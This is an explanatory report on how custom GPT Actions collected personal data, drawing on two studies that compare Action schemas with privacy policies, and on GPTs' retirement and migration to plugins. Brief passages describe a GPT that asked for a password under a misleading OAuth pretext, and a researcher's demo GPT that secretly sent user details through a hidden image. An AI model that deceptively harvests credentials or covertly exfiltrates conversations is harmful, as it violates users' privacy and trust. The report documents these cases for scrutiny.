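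### What workspace administrators could restrict

OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* describes stricter limits that organisations with these workspaces could set. One setting determined whether members could use all third-party GPTs, only those a workspace owner had approved, or none. Another, a domain allowlist, restricted Actions to domains the organisation had chosen. If the list was empty, Actions couldn't run.

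The allowlist applied only to GPTs created in the workspace. Suppose Tom's employer allows Actions to call only its own domain, so a GPT that Tom builds at work can't contact the restaurant. If the employer permits all third-party GPTs, Tom can still use the same account to open the restaurant's public GPT, which can send data to example.com. To prevent that, the employer also has to restrict third-party GPTs.

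Allowing a domain also allowed all its subdomains. This is convenient for a company that owns the whole domain, but risky with a cloud platform that gives each customer a subdomain. An administrator who entered the platform's main domain to permit one internal tool would also have permitted other customers' servers.

An allowlist controls only where data go, so even a strict one wouldn't stop a GPT from sending an entire conversation to an approved server. Administrators could investigate afterwards, however, because OpenAI made conversations with GPTs available through its compliance tools. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs*, when an Action's domain was not on the list, members might still see the GPT but find that the Action didn't work.

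### What OpenAI disclosed about enforcement

OpenAI disclosed the penalties it could impose but little about how often it used them. Under its 2024 policies, builders could face "warnings, sharing restrictions, or ineligibility for inclusion in the GPT Store". OpenAI could also suspend or close a builder's account. Its service terms allow it to remove any GPT at any time, for any reason and without notice. The developer terms let it test Actions but state that it is "not obligated to monitor" them.

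OpenAI's policies and help pages do not include the number of GPTs it has removed or any example of a builder it penalised for collecting too much data through an Action. It may well have penalised builders for this without publishing the cases.

Builders' own posts describe other kinds of violation. In *My GPT*, a builder received a removal notice that promised "a quick fix" but still couldn't share the GPT in the Store. He blamed the automated moderation system. *My GPT has been banned* concerns a GPT that corrected code for Stata, a statistics program. OpenAI banned it for harmful content after more than 10,000 uses, and the builder reported getting only automatic replies to requests for an explanation. Both accounts are one-sided, but they suggest that OpenAI did remove GPTs, including popular ones, and sometimes gave builders little explanation.

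Users could also report a GPT to OpenAI. Reports were a reasonable way to find offensive content, which users can see. They were less suited to finding excessive data collection, because users couldn't view a public GPT's settings and might have had only the approval dialogue as evidence.

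## What personal data do Actions request, and do privacy policies disclose it?

Two studies of public GPTs from early 2024 found that Actions requested email addresses, login credentials and occasionally medical records, and that few privacy policies disclosed everything an Action requested. ChatGPT didn't show users a public GPT's schema, but OpenAI's servers sent it, along with links to the privacy policies of the GPT's Actions, to anyone who requested the GPT by its ID. This let the researchers compare schemas with policies for thousands of Actions.

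The first study comes from Washington University in St. Louis. *Data Exposure from LLM Apps* (Jaff, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported early results on 2,596 Actions. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) revised the analysis and extended it to 4,592 Actions. The figures below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise. The second study is by Carrillo and colleagues.

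### Which GPTs the researchers examined

Jaff and colleagues gathered links from 13 sources, including OpenAI's own store, and downloaded 119,543 GPTs. About 4.6% had Actions, nearly twice the share in Carrillo and colleagues' larger collection. Neither group had a complete index of GPTs, so the gap is unsurprising, but it makes any estimate of the total number of GPTs with Actions very rough.

Carrillo and colleagues could reliably extract parameters from only 5,286 of the 8,192 GPTs with Actions in their collection, because some schemas had an inconsistent structure. They left out the others, more than a third of the total, and didn't report whether these differed from the GPTs they kept.

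Both groups relied on third-party listings from the same few months, so their samples probably share many GPTs. Agreement between their results is therefore a good check on their methods but a weaker check on whether the samples were typical.

### How they classified the parameters

Jaff and colleagues began with a list of 79 types of data and labelled about 1,000 parameter descriptions by hand. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the rest, giving it the five most similar hand-labelled examples for each description. About 35% of descriptions didn't fit any type, so they added more types. The final list had 145 types in 24 categories and covered 92% of descriptions.

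Three reviewers then checked 2,013 randomly chosen labels and found that nearly 92% had the right type. The model did worst when a description was empty, ambiguous or covered several kinds of data. For instance, it applied the label "URL" to a setting that controls whether to use short URLs.

Some of the 145 types, such as sports teams, recipes and weather measurements, are not personal, so the number shows how varied Actions were but is a poor measure of privacy.

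To count only personal data, Carrillo and colleagues drew up 83 categories of it, based on an earlier list and on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Three of the researchers independently labelled a first set of parameters, and their agreement was only moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59). After they clarified the guidelines, alpha rose to 0.84 on the next set. They used the resulting 775 labelled examples to train RoBERTa, a much smaller language model than GPT-4o.

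The trained model reached a macro F1 score of 87%, compared with 61% for GPT-4o on the same task. An F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the parameters that belong in a category and rarely includes others. The macro score averages this over all categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Some rare categories had few test examples, such as phone numbers with two and passwords with 14.

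### How much of the requested data was personal?

Carrillo and colleagues found 44,102 parameters and classified 15,392 of them, about 35%, as sensitive or personal. That percentage depends heavily on conversation parameters, URLs and languages, which account for 10,144 of the 15,392. The researchers caution that such parameters are only sometimes sensitive. A URL might lead to somebody's CV or to a news article, and a language parameter may contain only "English".

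Without those three categories, 5,248 parameters remain, or about 12% of the total. This count is too strict, since a conversation parameter can carry a person's medical history, but 35% overstates the share of parameters for personal details.

The remaining categories also include some harmless parameters. Four of the six parameters in the restaurant's two endpoints would probably count as personal under this scheme: Tom's name and email address, but also the date and time of the booking. The model also correctly recognised only 84% of the non-personal parameters in its tests. If it made similar mistakes across the whole dataset, some of the 15,392 parameters don't belong in any personal category.

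The two studies agree fairly well on particular kinds of data:

| Data requested | Jaff and colleagues | Carrillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, API keys and other credentials | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Email address | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Name | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Date of birth | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Phone number | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Health or medical data | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Each figure is a share of the GPTs with Actions in that study. The right-hand column is calculated from Carrillo and colleagues' breakdown of the 5,054 GPTs whose policies they assessed. It is approximate because the paper isn't fully consistent about how many GPTs requested each type. Even so, the two groups got similar results for the most common types, using different lists and different models.

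Email addresses are the clearest case of ordinary personal data. Carrillo and colleagues found 654 email parameters, which their model was good at recognising. Many of these parameters presumably had an obvious purpose, as in the restaurant's booking form.

Some GPTs requested many types of personal data. A medical assistant asked for eleven, including a patient ID, home address and date of birth. A GPT for hiring or job searching asked for ten, including salary. Another collected social media histories and needed the name and phone number of the person to look up. That person might never have used ChatGPT and would have had no chance to refuse.

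Requests for a type of data could affect many people even when few GPTs made them. Only about 44 GPTs had a parameter for a CV, but together they had accumulated 972,649 conversations. GPTs that requested medical histories had 8,258. These totals include every conversation with those GPTs, whether or not the user supplied the data or the GPT called its Action.

### Did outside services request more than builders did?

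Jaff and colleagues report that third-party Actions collected 6.03% more data on average than first-party ones, a difference of about 0.3 items for an Action that requests five.

This small difference can't show whether users were safer when the GPT's builder also operated the API. The researchers counted an Action as third-party if its domain differed from the GPT builder's, and 82.9% of Actions met that test. But builders often run small projects on a cloud platform's domain, so the test can label a builder's own Action as third-party. The study gives this label to its main example of an Action that collects passwords, although the study's references credit the Action and the GPT to what appears to be the same developer.

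### How many Actions asked for passwords?

Carrillo and colleagues counted 779 password parameters, 1.8% of the total. Many of these were probably for API keys. The prompt they gave GPT-4o to help find training examples described API keys as credentials similar to passwords, and their appendix treats "api key login credential" as belonging in the password category.

Jaff and colleagues found that 6.1% of GPTs with Actions had a parameter for an API key, 2.2% had one for an access token and only 0.7%, about 40 GPTs in their sample, had one for a password.

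The studies describe the whole 9.1% as collecting prohibited data, because OpenAI's rules barred builders from asking users for passwords or API keys. That is right if the user has to supply the key, but a builder who writes their own key into the schema isn't collecting one from users. The studies don't report how many of the API key parameters contained a builder's own key.

Requests for passwords are harder to explain innocently. Jaff and colleagues tested Cax TaskPal, a GPT for managing tasks, by asking it to log in to an account. It replied that it needed a username and password for OAuth, and sent both to the Action's server. OAuth is designed so that users don't have to give their passwords to third parties. The builder may have misunderstood this, as many on OpenAI's forum did, but a user who believed the GPT would still have given away a working password.

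The 2024 version of the study provides some evidence about whether OpenAI removed GPTs like this one. The researchers examined 175 GPTs with Actions that disappeared during their survey. The most common likely reasons were advertising or analytics (61 cases) and an API that no longer worked (59). Collecting passwords isn't among the reasons they list. However, they inferred the reasons from outside, and some builders may have deleted their own GPTs.

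### How often did policies disclose the data?

#### Jaff and colleagues: 5.8% of Actions

Jaff and colleagues retrieved privacy policies for about 94% of Actions. A language model picked out the sentences about data collection and compared each one with every item in the schema. It labelled a disclosure "clear" if a sentence named the item, "vague" if a sentence covered it in broader terms, and "omitted" if no sentence mentioned it. Two other labels covered policies that contradicted themselves or wrongly denied collecting the data. When several sentences were relevant, the researchers kept the most favourable label.

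Privacy policies omitted most of the data items that Actions request. They did better on personal information such as names and email addresses, but still omitted 67% of those items and clearly disclosed only 25%. They omitted 93% of items involving passwords and other credentials, and all health data. One GPT with a broken privacy policy link asked users to upload X-rays and sent them to its Action's server as encoded text, which got around the rule that requests couldn't contain images.

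According to the study's results section, 5.8% of Actions had data collection that was "consistent" with their privacy policies, a category that includes vague disclosures. This figure is best known as the share of Actions that clearly disclosed their data collection, but that share would be lower. One Action in the researchers' list of good examples had 20 vague disclosures and no clear ones.

Other features of the study lower the figure. An Action had to disclose every item, even non-personal ones such as a weather service's units of temperature, which few people would expect a privacy policy to mention.

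The language model also missed many disclosures. Reviewers checked 625 of its judgements and found that 87% were correct. It caught nearly all the undisclosed items, but 13% of the items it flagged as undisclosed had been disclosed. If these rates describe the same set of items, it wrongly flagged about 73 of the roughly 150 disclosed items. One common mistake was failing to recognise that "all user input" covers a search query. The true share of Actions that disclosed everything, at least vaguely, is therefore probably higher than 5.8%, and could be much higher.

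#### Carrillo and colleagues: 39 GPTs

Carrillo and colleagues assessed traceability, or how fully a privacy policy mentions the personal data in the schema. They extracted statements about data collection with PoliGraph-er, a tool for analysing privacy policies, and used GPT-4o-mini to match these statements to their own categories. They then sorted the GPTs as follows:

| Traceability | Meaning | GPTs | Share |
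|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | The policy mentions every type of personal data requested | 792 | 15.0% |
| Partial | It mentions only some types, or is vague | 2,258 | 42.7% |
| Broken | There is no working policy, or it mentions none of the types | 2,004 | 37.9% |
| Not assessed | The policy isn't in English | 232 | 4.4% |

Carrillo and colleagues suggest that their figure is higher than Jaff and colleagues' 5.8% because they expected policies to disclose only data covered by privacy regulations. But 753 of the 792 GPTs with complete traceability requested no personal data, so they had nothing to disclose. Only the other 39 requested personal data and disclosed all of it.

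The paper counts at least 3,879 GPTs with one or more personal parameters, so those 39 are about 1% of them. The 39 requested only 42 types of personal data between them, so nearly all requested just one. Almost no GPT in the study both requested several types and had a policy that covered them all.

This standard is strict in some ways. A GPT that disclosed collecting an email address but not a language setting counted as partial. So did one that relied on its company's general policy, because that policy didn't describe the GPT specifically. A user of a well-known company's GPT might reasonably consider the general policy adequate.

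The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to match statements in privacy policies to categories of data. The matching was right in about 88% of the cases they checked, but it was less reliable for email addresses than for most other data. Only four of the ten email address matches they checked were correct. GPT-4o-mini had treated "paypal" and "openai account", for example, as mentions of an email address. Mistakes like these would make policies look more complete than they were.

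Carrillo and colleagues also looked at whether requests for certain kinds of data were associated with worse privacy policies. GPTs that requested financial data stood out, with odds of broken traceability nearly ten times those of other GPTs. However, few GPTs requested financial data, and the overall association was negligible by the researchers' own measure.

### Borrowed, generated and irrelevant policies

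A privacy policy can fail to mention an Action's data because nobody wrote it for that Action. Jaff and colleagues found that nearly 39% of policies appeared more than once for distinct Actions. They looked at the policies that appeared at least four times, and found these kinds among them:

| What the link contained | Share of these repeated policies |
|---|---|
| The policy of another service, such as Google or GitHub | 33.5% |
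| Nothing | 27.0% |
| A policy shared by several Actions from one company | 19.2% |
| Code for displaying a policy | 17.8% |
| OpenAI's own privacy policy | 5.3% |
| An invisible image for tracking visitors | 3.8% |

Not all of these were failures by the builder. A company with several Actions can reasonably use one policy for all of them. Where the researchers found code, someone opening the link in a browser might well have seen a normal policy. But users can't learn from OpenAI's policy what the restaurant does with bookings.

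Carrillo and colleagues found similar shortcuts. Two websites that generate privacy policies, privacypolicyonline.com and freeprivacypolicy.com, hosted 379 and 180 of the policies they recorded. Another 388 links went to google.com, and 142 went to the Canadian government's website, in some cases to the text of legislation, which may set out what a policy has to contain but doesn't identify who keeps a user's email address.

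These counts show how common the shortcuts were relative to one another, but they aren't numbers of GPTs, since the paper's count for one popular web-browsing service is higher than the number of GPTs in the whole sample. A policy's address is also an imperfect guide to its quality. If an Action calls a Google service directly, Google's policy is the relevant one, and a builder can edit a generated policy to describe an Action accurately.

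Some builders used privacy policy templates without editing them. Durner, in *Privacy Concerns in ChatGPT's GPT Ecosystem*, describes Moon Wallet, a cryptocurrency trading Action that Jaff and colleagues examined in the 2024 version of their paper. It requested 108 items of data, including payment and financial information, and its privacy policy mentioned none of them. The builder had left the template's blanks unfilled, including a placeholder for choosing between "website" and "app". Durner's account is second-hand, and Jaff and colleagues dropped the example from their revised version without explaining why.

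Moon Wallet supplied a privacy policy URL, as OpenAI required, but the policy on that page was obviously unfinished.

An adequate policy can be short. *Privacy Policy* (2026), written for a custom GPT's Action and hosted by Osaka University, states that the service may receive users' messages or form inputs, session identifiers, and details such as the time of each request, and that it may store logs for research. Users can learn from these few lines that the operator may keep what they type, which is more than they could learn from most of the policies in either study.

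### What a schema can't show

Both studies relied mainly on schemas, and the researchers ran only a few Actions to see what a server received. An optional phone number field might stay empty in most conversations, and some Actions may never have run. Jaff and colleagues found that 1.93% of GPTs with Actions included "OpenAI Profile", an example that OpenAI provided in the GPT editor. Its functions included retrieving a user's phone number and email address. The researchers suspect many builders added it by accident.

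A schema can also understate the data an Action collects, because the model has to interpret vague parameters such as `notes`. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* notes that these interpretations can be imprecise and lead to unwanted data collection. The study examined GPTs' instructions as well as their Actions, and looked for unnecessary data as well as sensitive data. Counting email parameters doesn't distinguish between the restaurant, which needs Tom's email address to confirm his booking, and a weather service, which has no use for it.

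Neither the schema nor the policy shows what happened to the data after collection, and Carrillo and colleagues excluded storage and later use from their study. An operator may have ignored a complete policy, or deleted every request within seconds despite broken traceability. The results are evidence of widespread missing disclosure, but they don't establish how many operators misused the data they received.

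The studies also don't show whether disclosure improved after early 2024. Carrillo and colleagues found that 87% of the GPTs in their dataset were still public when they checked again, but the builders could have changed the schemas or rewritten the policies in the meantime. The researchers call for a study that follows GPTs over time.

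## What is the evidence that builders collect conversations without telling users?

There is good evidence that many Actions requested users' messages and that few privacy policies fully covered this. The evidence that builders deliberately hid the collection is much weaker.

"Silent collection" can mean four different things: the schema has a parameter for the user's message, the message reaches the API operator's server, the privacy policy doesn't disclose this, or the user either has no chance to refuse or is misled into agreeing. If the restaurant adds an `original_text` field to `bookTable`, anyone who reads the schema can see that it requests Tom's message, but they would need to see the outgoing request to know that his remark about chemotherapy was sent. Even if the restaurant's privacy policy doesn't mention any of this, ChatGPT might have shown Tom the text before he clicked "Allow".

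### How many GPTs requested the message?

Carrillo and colleagues found 5,083 conversation parameters, which are fields broad enough to hold the user's whole message or conversation. These made up 11.5% of all parameters in the dataset, about twice the share of any other category of personal data. The researchers report that 1,831 GPTs captured conversations this way, and that only 0.5% of those GPTs had privacy policies that disclosed it.

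The category includes parameters with names like `original_text` and `messages`, but also ambiguous fields that might not receive a whole message. The researchers at first disagreed about how to label generic names such as `user_input`, which a translation service could use for the sentence it has to translate. The 5,083 fields are therefore those that could carry a message, and some services had a good reason to collect one.

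The number of GPTs with conversation parameters is also uncertain. The paper's breakdown by traceability has 2,437, not 1,831: 10 with complete traceability, 1,677 with partial and 750 with broken. The journal lists the materials behind Carrillo and colleagues' results as reproduced, which makes a simple calculation error less likely, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Depending on which total is correct, between about a third and a half of the GPTs in the study had a conversation parameter.

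The 0.5% figure probably underestimates the share of policies that mentioned users' messages. It matches the 10 GPTs with complete traceability, so it excludes any policy that mentioned messages but omitted another type of personal data. For example, none of the GPTs with a language parameter had complete traceability.

In the 2025 version of the Washington University study, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each item of data separately. They found that 46.5% of GPTs with Actions collected search queries, which included both raw and processed user input. Privacy policies omitted 85% of the items in the query category and 66% of those in the message category, which also covers emails and user feedback. The figure for queries is probably somewhat too high, since their model missed some disclosures. Even so, most policies in both studies seem not to have mentioned this kind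 of data.

### The builder who asked for masked names

One builder defined an `original_text` parameter to collect users' requests and improve the API, and told the model to replace names and other sensitive data with asterisks.

Carrillo and colleagues conclude that the builder expected the model or OpenAI's platform to remove sensitive data before it reached the API. That is plausible, but the builder clearly wanted the message itself and explained why in the schema, which users couldn't see. The researchers don't report whether the builder's privacy policy gave the same explanation.

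Another of their examples is the field `isContainsPrivateInfo`. Judging by its name, the model had to send the API operator a value indicating whether a message contained private information. A builder who added this field must have realised that such information might arrive.

### What reached the researchers' servers

Carrillo and colleagues used their own servers to rebuild three Actions from their dataset: the weather Action, the résumé builder and one with an `original_text` parameter. They then compared the messages they typed with what each server received.

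The `original_text` parameter contained the whole message, and the model hadn't masked any of the personal information. For Tom's booking, the difference would look like this:

```
What the builder asked for:
"... Book it under **, **."

What the server would receive:
"... Book it under Tom Reed, tom@example.com."
```

Successful masking wouldn't have protected Tom much either. The sentence about his wife's chemotherapy contains no name, so it might have stayed in the text. The same request would have carried his name and email address in separate fields, because the restaurant needs them for the booking.

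When the schema had no such parameter, the server received no conversation text. This is good evidence that the builder's schema caused the collection and that ChatGPT wasn't adding the conversation to every request.

The researchers did not observe any real builder's server, so their test shows what an Action with this schema could receive, but not whether the original builder received, stored or read anyone's messages. The researchers also claim that builders received "full conversations", but their test showed only a full prompt, which is one message. A parameter called `messages` might also collect earlier parts of a chat, but they didn't test one. They also don't report how often the masking failed, and a different model might follow the instruction more reliably.

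Builders also don't always receive the text they ask for. In *Why is my custom GPT not logging every answer?*, ChatGPT often skipped the logging call.

### Advertising and other shared Actions

Sometimes the message went to a company whose Action appeared in many different GPTs. Wu and colleagues list the most common of these shared Actions, including the following:

| Action | Purpose | Share of GPTs with Actions | Examples of the data it requested |
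|---|---|---|---|
| WebPilot | Browsing the web | 6.06% | URLs, domain names, user interaction data |
| AdIntelli | Advertising | 3.50% | The GPT's name and description, keywords from the conversation |
| Analytics to improve this assistant | Usage analysis | 0.54% | Search queries |

In their sample, these percentages come to roughly 330, 190 and 30 GPTs.

AdIntelli's data, unlike the web addresses WebPilot needed to do its job, didn't help the GPT answer the user. AdIntelli's maker promoted it on Product Hunt, a site for launching new products, as a way for builders to earn money from advertisements in GPT conversations. OpenAI had by then lifted its restrictions on advertising in GPTs, according to Wu and colleagues, but it didn't condone analytics Actions.

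The researchers tried two GPTs that contained advertising Actions. When they asked AI Tool Hunt for the best AI tool for analysing data, AdIntelli received the words "analyzing data" and the GPT's name and description, which are hardly sensitive.

Their test of Healthy Chef, a recipe GPT, is more troubling. They gave it some ingredients and mentioned that a doctor had found high blood sugar. Spoonacular, which supplied the recipes, received only the ingredients and the words "low carb". Adzedek, an advertising service, received the message, including the doctor's finding. Unlike the `original_text` test, this test involved a live GPT and a real company's server.

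After the transfer, ChatGPT showed the user Adzedek's address and the text, under a notice that the information "was shared". The researchers don't say whether ChatGPT had asked for approval first. Healthy Chef's builder had chosen to include Adzedek, but there is no evidence that the builder received a copy of the message.

Advertising doesn't require the whole message. Teads, another advertising company, gives builders instructions for an Action that extracts three to ten topic keywords and avoids names, email addresses and other personal data. This would send much less than Healthy Chef did, but it still relies on the model to identify personal data. In Tom's chat, the model could easily treat "chemotherapy" as a topic and send it.

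### Could a shared Action follow someone between GPTs?

Wu and colleagues warn that AdIntelli could track users across GPTs because so many GPTs included it, but they didn't observe it doing so.

To recognise Tom in two GPTs, the operator would need a piece of data that was the same in both. The temporary user ID probably wouldn't work, because it changed between GPTs when a developer tested it. The data AdIntelli received from AI Tool Hunt included no name, email address or account. The operator could recognise Tom if its Action collected whole messages and he typed his email address in both chats, or if the Action used OAuth and he signed in to the same account in both. WebPilot might also learn who he was from a URL, such as the address of his online CV. If Tom clicked on an advertisement, the page would open in his own browser, where the advertiser could use cookies to recognise him.

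Information could also move between a GPT's Actions. They shared the same context, so the model could put details meant for one service into a request to another. This happened when Adzedek received a message about a recipe. In both studies, about nine in ten GPTs with Actions had only one. Among those with more than one, 72% in Carrillo and colleagues' dataset connected to entirely different domains, and 55% in Wu and colleagues' dataset connected to more than one online service.

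WebPilot appeared alongside more than 60 other Actions, including AdIntelli in 13 GPTs. AdIntelli also appeared with the analytics Action in three GPTs. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPTs might be developing like the web, where advertising and analytics services often load together to target advertisements. Three GPTs are weak evidence for that comparison, although the commercial incentive is the same.

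Integration services such as Zapier make data harder to follow because a single call can start a workflow involving several other services. Carrillo and colleagues found that the linked privacy policies were usually too general to explain what each service received. A user might therefore approve a request to Zapier without knowing where the data would go next.

### Which named cases are confirmed?

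There are few known cases, and the best documented come from researchers' own tests. The table shows how far each case supports the four claims. It includes two unnamed builders for comparison and Cax TaskPal, which collected a password rather than a conversation.

| Case | Did the Action request the message? | Did the data reach a server? | Did the policy leave it out? | Was the user unasked or misled? |
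|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy Chef, with Adzedek | Yes | Yes | Not reported | ChatGPT displayed the text, but prior approval is not reported |
| AI Tool Hunt, with AdIntelli | Only keywords | Yes | Not reported | ChatGPT displayed the data, but prior approval is not reported |
| Cax TaskPal | No, a username and password | Yes | Not reported | The GPT asked openly but gave a misleading reason |
| Builder with `original_text` | Yes | Only on the researchers' server | Not reported | Not shown |
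| Builder with a logging endpoint | Yes, with ChatGPT's answer | Sometimes, by the builder's account | Not reported | Not reported |

No case in the table establishes all four claims. Healthy Chef comes closest, but the researchers did not report what Adzedek's privacy policy contained or whether ChatGPT asked for approval.

Security companies and researchers have published other examples, but these are weaker evidence. Harmonic Security's *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing?* (2025) names Doc Maker as a GPT that could send data to an outside site, but this is expected of a GPT that relies on an outside service, and the article doesn't show that anybody concealed it. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenAI Custom GPTs* describes a GPT that sent information about a user's location and bank to an outside API, but the company had built the GPT itself to demonstrate the risk. Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*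 describes a tic-tac-toe GPT that the security researcher Johann Rehberger built himself and reported to OpenAI in November 2023. It secretly sent users' details to a server through a hidden image rather than an Action, which showed that such theft was possible but not that any builder had committed it.

A participant in the forum thread *Exposed action schemas and chat content* made the more direct claim that a website for tracking GPTs stored the content of chats if a builder signed up for it. Others asked for the website's name, but the claim remains unconfirmed.

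It is also hard to tell how OpenAI responded to this kind of collection. Wu and colleagues write that rule-breaking apps had been removed only after public attention, but they call this evidence anecdotal and cite a Reddit comment. The 2024 version of the study linked the disappearance of certain GPTs to advertising or analytics. OpenAI may have removed some of them, but the researchers inferred those reasons.

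The small number of confirmed cases isn't strong evidence that the practice was rare, because outsiders could read schemas and send test messages but couldn't inspect an operator's server.

### Why did builders want users' messages?

Many builders had an ordinary reason to want more information. OpenAI gave them little beyond a conversation count and an average rating, so a builder whose GPT performed badly couldn't see what people had asked it. In *Better visibility into user behavior in GPT admin is a must*, a builder who didn't expect to see conversations still wanted ratings, feedback and some indication of where chats went, and wasn't willing to spend much time improving GPTs without them. The builder who started *Custom GPT Analytics* wanted to make money from the GPT, and so wanted to know who its users were and what they asked.

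Builders could have met some of these needs without collecting messages. A participant in *Where can I see how many users try gpts I create?* used an Amazon service to track the number of API calls and errors, which required no text from the chat. In the thread about better visibility, somebody suggested an Action that regularly asked users for feedback, so users would know they were giving it. Debugging is a better reason to keep a message. If the restaurant's GPT books the wrong Friday, its developer may need Tom's exact words to find out why. But the restaurant could keep those words for only a few days and explain this in its privacy policy.

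#### Did builders think it was allowed?

Builders disagreed about whether logging was allowed. The builder who started the thread *How to log user's conversations in database for a custom GPT* wanted to save conversations for analysis. Someone replied that this would violate users' privacy and OpenAI's terms.

A participant in a second thread with the same title noted that OpenAI required a privacy policy and asked whether builders could therefore store queries for analytics and training if the policy disclosed it. Another participant distinguished between storing what an endpoint receives and trying to capture every exchange: "One is fine, the other isn't."

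This distinction works for a narrow schema. If the restaurant logs a date and a party size, it keeps only what it needed to find a table. The distinction doesn't work for a conversation parameter, because the builder has already decided that the endpoint will receive the message, so storing it captures the exchange. When Peter, in *Logging conversations with GPT in database*, asked about saving chats to improve his GPT, a reply made the same point more bluntly, saying that "spying" on conversations users thought were private wasn't supported "unless you are building an action API".

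Disclosure wouldn't have been enough under OpenAI's 2025 developer terms either, because they didn't allow builders to store requests for analytics or service improvement. The forum participants may have been arguing under earlier terms, and their disagreement suggests that the rules weren't obvious to builders.

#### Misunderstanding or concealment?

Misunderstanding is the more likely explanation for the `original_text` field, because someone who wanted to collect names is unlikely to have told the model to remove them. It is a weaker explanation for why the builder would have kept the field, since reading a few unmasked messages would have shown that the instruction had failed. Nobody outside knows whether the builder read any. Carrillo and colleagues describe such misunderstandings as widespread, but the paper quotes only one builder's instruction.

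They also suggest that some builders may intentionally obscure risky data flows. The source they cite for this explains how an attacker could exploit a ChatGPT plugin, so it isn't evidence that a GPT builder concealed anything.

False statements in privacy policies would be better evidence of concealment than omissions. About 12% of the Actions in Wu and colleagues' study had policies shorter than 500 characters, and some of these policies stated that the service collected no personal data. If an Action with that statement had a conversation parameter, its policy would have misled anyone who relied on it. But policies contradicted themselves or wrongly denied the collection for only about 3% of query items and 7% of message items. Far more often, they didn't mention the data at all. Some builders had copied their policies from templates, so even a false denial could have been careless.

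The forum threads make the innocent explanations believable, but they can't show how common those explanations were, because a builder who planned to deceive users had little reason to ask for help on OpenAI's own forum. Builders' responses to being told about a problem would be better evidence. Wu and colleagues reported the problematic GPTs and Actions to OpenAI and their developers, but they don't say whether any developer then removed a parameter or corrected a policy.

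## What replaces Actions when custom GPTs are retired?

OpenAI chose plugins to replace custom GPTs. A plugin adds reusable instructions, reference files and connected services to ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI's migration tool could move much of a GPT to a plugin, but not its Actions. To keep an outside connection, builders had to switch to an app that ChatGPT already supported or run a server that follows a newer standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

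### The retirement timetable

| Date | What changed or was due to change | Who it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 August 2026 | No new GPTs | Personal accounts (Free, Go, Plus and Pro) |
| 22 September 2026 | Planned start of migration | Affected Enterprise workspaces |
| 26 October 2026 | No new GPTs | Affected Enterprise workspaces, except FedRAMP ones |
| 11 December 2026 | Standard retirement date | GPTs without a later date |
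| 11 February 2027 | Later retirement date | FedRAMP workspaces and those with an approved deferral |

FedRAMP is the United States government's programme for approving cloud services.

According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the dates for a public GPT depend on where it was created, not on the user's plan. If the restaurant had built its GPT in an affected Enterprise workspace, the Enterprise dates would have applied even when Tom opened it from a personal account.

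OpenAI's help pages don't give the date personal accounts lost the ability to create GPTs. The restriction was in force by 18 August, when a builder quoted it in the forum post *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026).

The Enterprise dates seem to have moved at least once. Pickaxe, a competitor of OpenAI's GPT builder, listed 17 September for the start of migration and 25 September for the end of creation. The later dates in the table come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, which include a warning that dates may change.

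In November, OpenAI's help pages still gave the last retirement date as 11 February 2027, but on 2 December *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (Blanco, 2026) cited OpenAI's FAQ for 28 February. OpenAI may have changed the date in between, or Blanco may have made a mistake. A workspace with a deferral could more safely rely on its own notice from OpenAI.

### What migration carried over

The migration tool turned a GPT's instructions into a skill, a set of written instructions that ChatGPT can load for a particular kind of task. The other parts of a GPT fared differently:

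| Part of the GPT | What happened in migration |
|---|---|
| Knowledge files | Could transfer |
| Connected apps | Could become part of the plugin |
| Conversation starters | Might not transfer |
| Unpublished changes | Didn't transfer |
| Old chats | Might not transfer, but stayed accessible in ChatGPT |
| Other people's access | The builder had to share the plugin separately |
| Actions | Didn't transfer |

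The details about files, access and old chats come from OpenAI's November notice to users, which enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026) summarises. Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati* (2026) mentions the uncertainty over conversation starters and chats. Blanco explains that the tool used the latest published version of a GPT.

A GPT couldn't have both Actions and apps, so one with Actions had no apps to carry over. After migration, the restaurant's plugin would have its instructions for taking bookings but no way to look up a table. Those instructions might still tell the model to use `findTables`, which would no longer exist. OpenAI told builders to set up and test a replacement for the Actions before relying on the plugin.

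Migration also made the original GPT read-only, although people could keep using it until its retirement date. A builder who migrated early could no longer correct the old Action. If the restaurant wanted to remove an `original_text` field, it had to do so before migrating.

Builders could share a plugin by submitting it to OpenAI's public directory, which doesn't accept every submission, or by sending people a ZIP file. Someone who had only used another person's GPT couldn't migrate it and had no guaranteed access to its replacement. For these users, OpenAI suggested a project, which keeps chats, instructions and files together.

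OpenAI had asked developers to move before, in December 2023, when it emailed the makers of the original plugins, which were separate add-ons for calling APIs, to ask them to turn their work into GPTs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* (2023). Those developers could at least import their existing schemas.

### How to rebuild an Action

Some builders could use an existing app. Info Data gives Gmail, Google Drive and Slack as examples of services that a plugin can include. The restaurant has its own booking system, so it would need an MCP server.

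MCP is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The server gives ChatGPT a list of tools, which resemble the endpoints in an Action's schema. The restaurant could define its booking tool like this:

```json
{
  "name": "bookTable",
  "description": "Reserves a table at the restaurant.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["slot_id", "name", "email"],
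    "properties": {
      "slot_id": {"type": "string"},
      "name": {"type": "string"},
      "email": {"type": "string"}
    }
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The three input fields are the same as before. The annotations are new and describe a tool that makes a change, doesn't destroy anything and interacts with an outside system. The restaurant could keep its existing API and have the MCP server pass the bookings to it.

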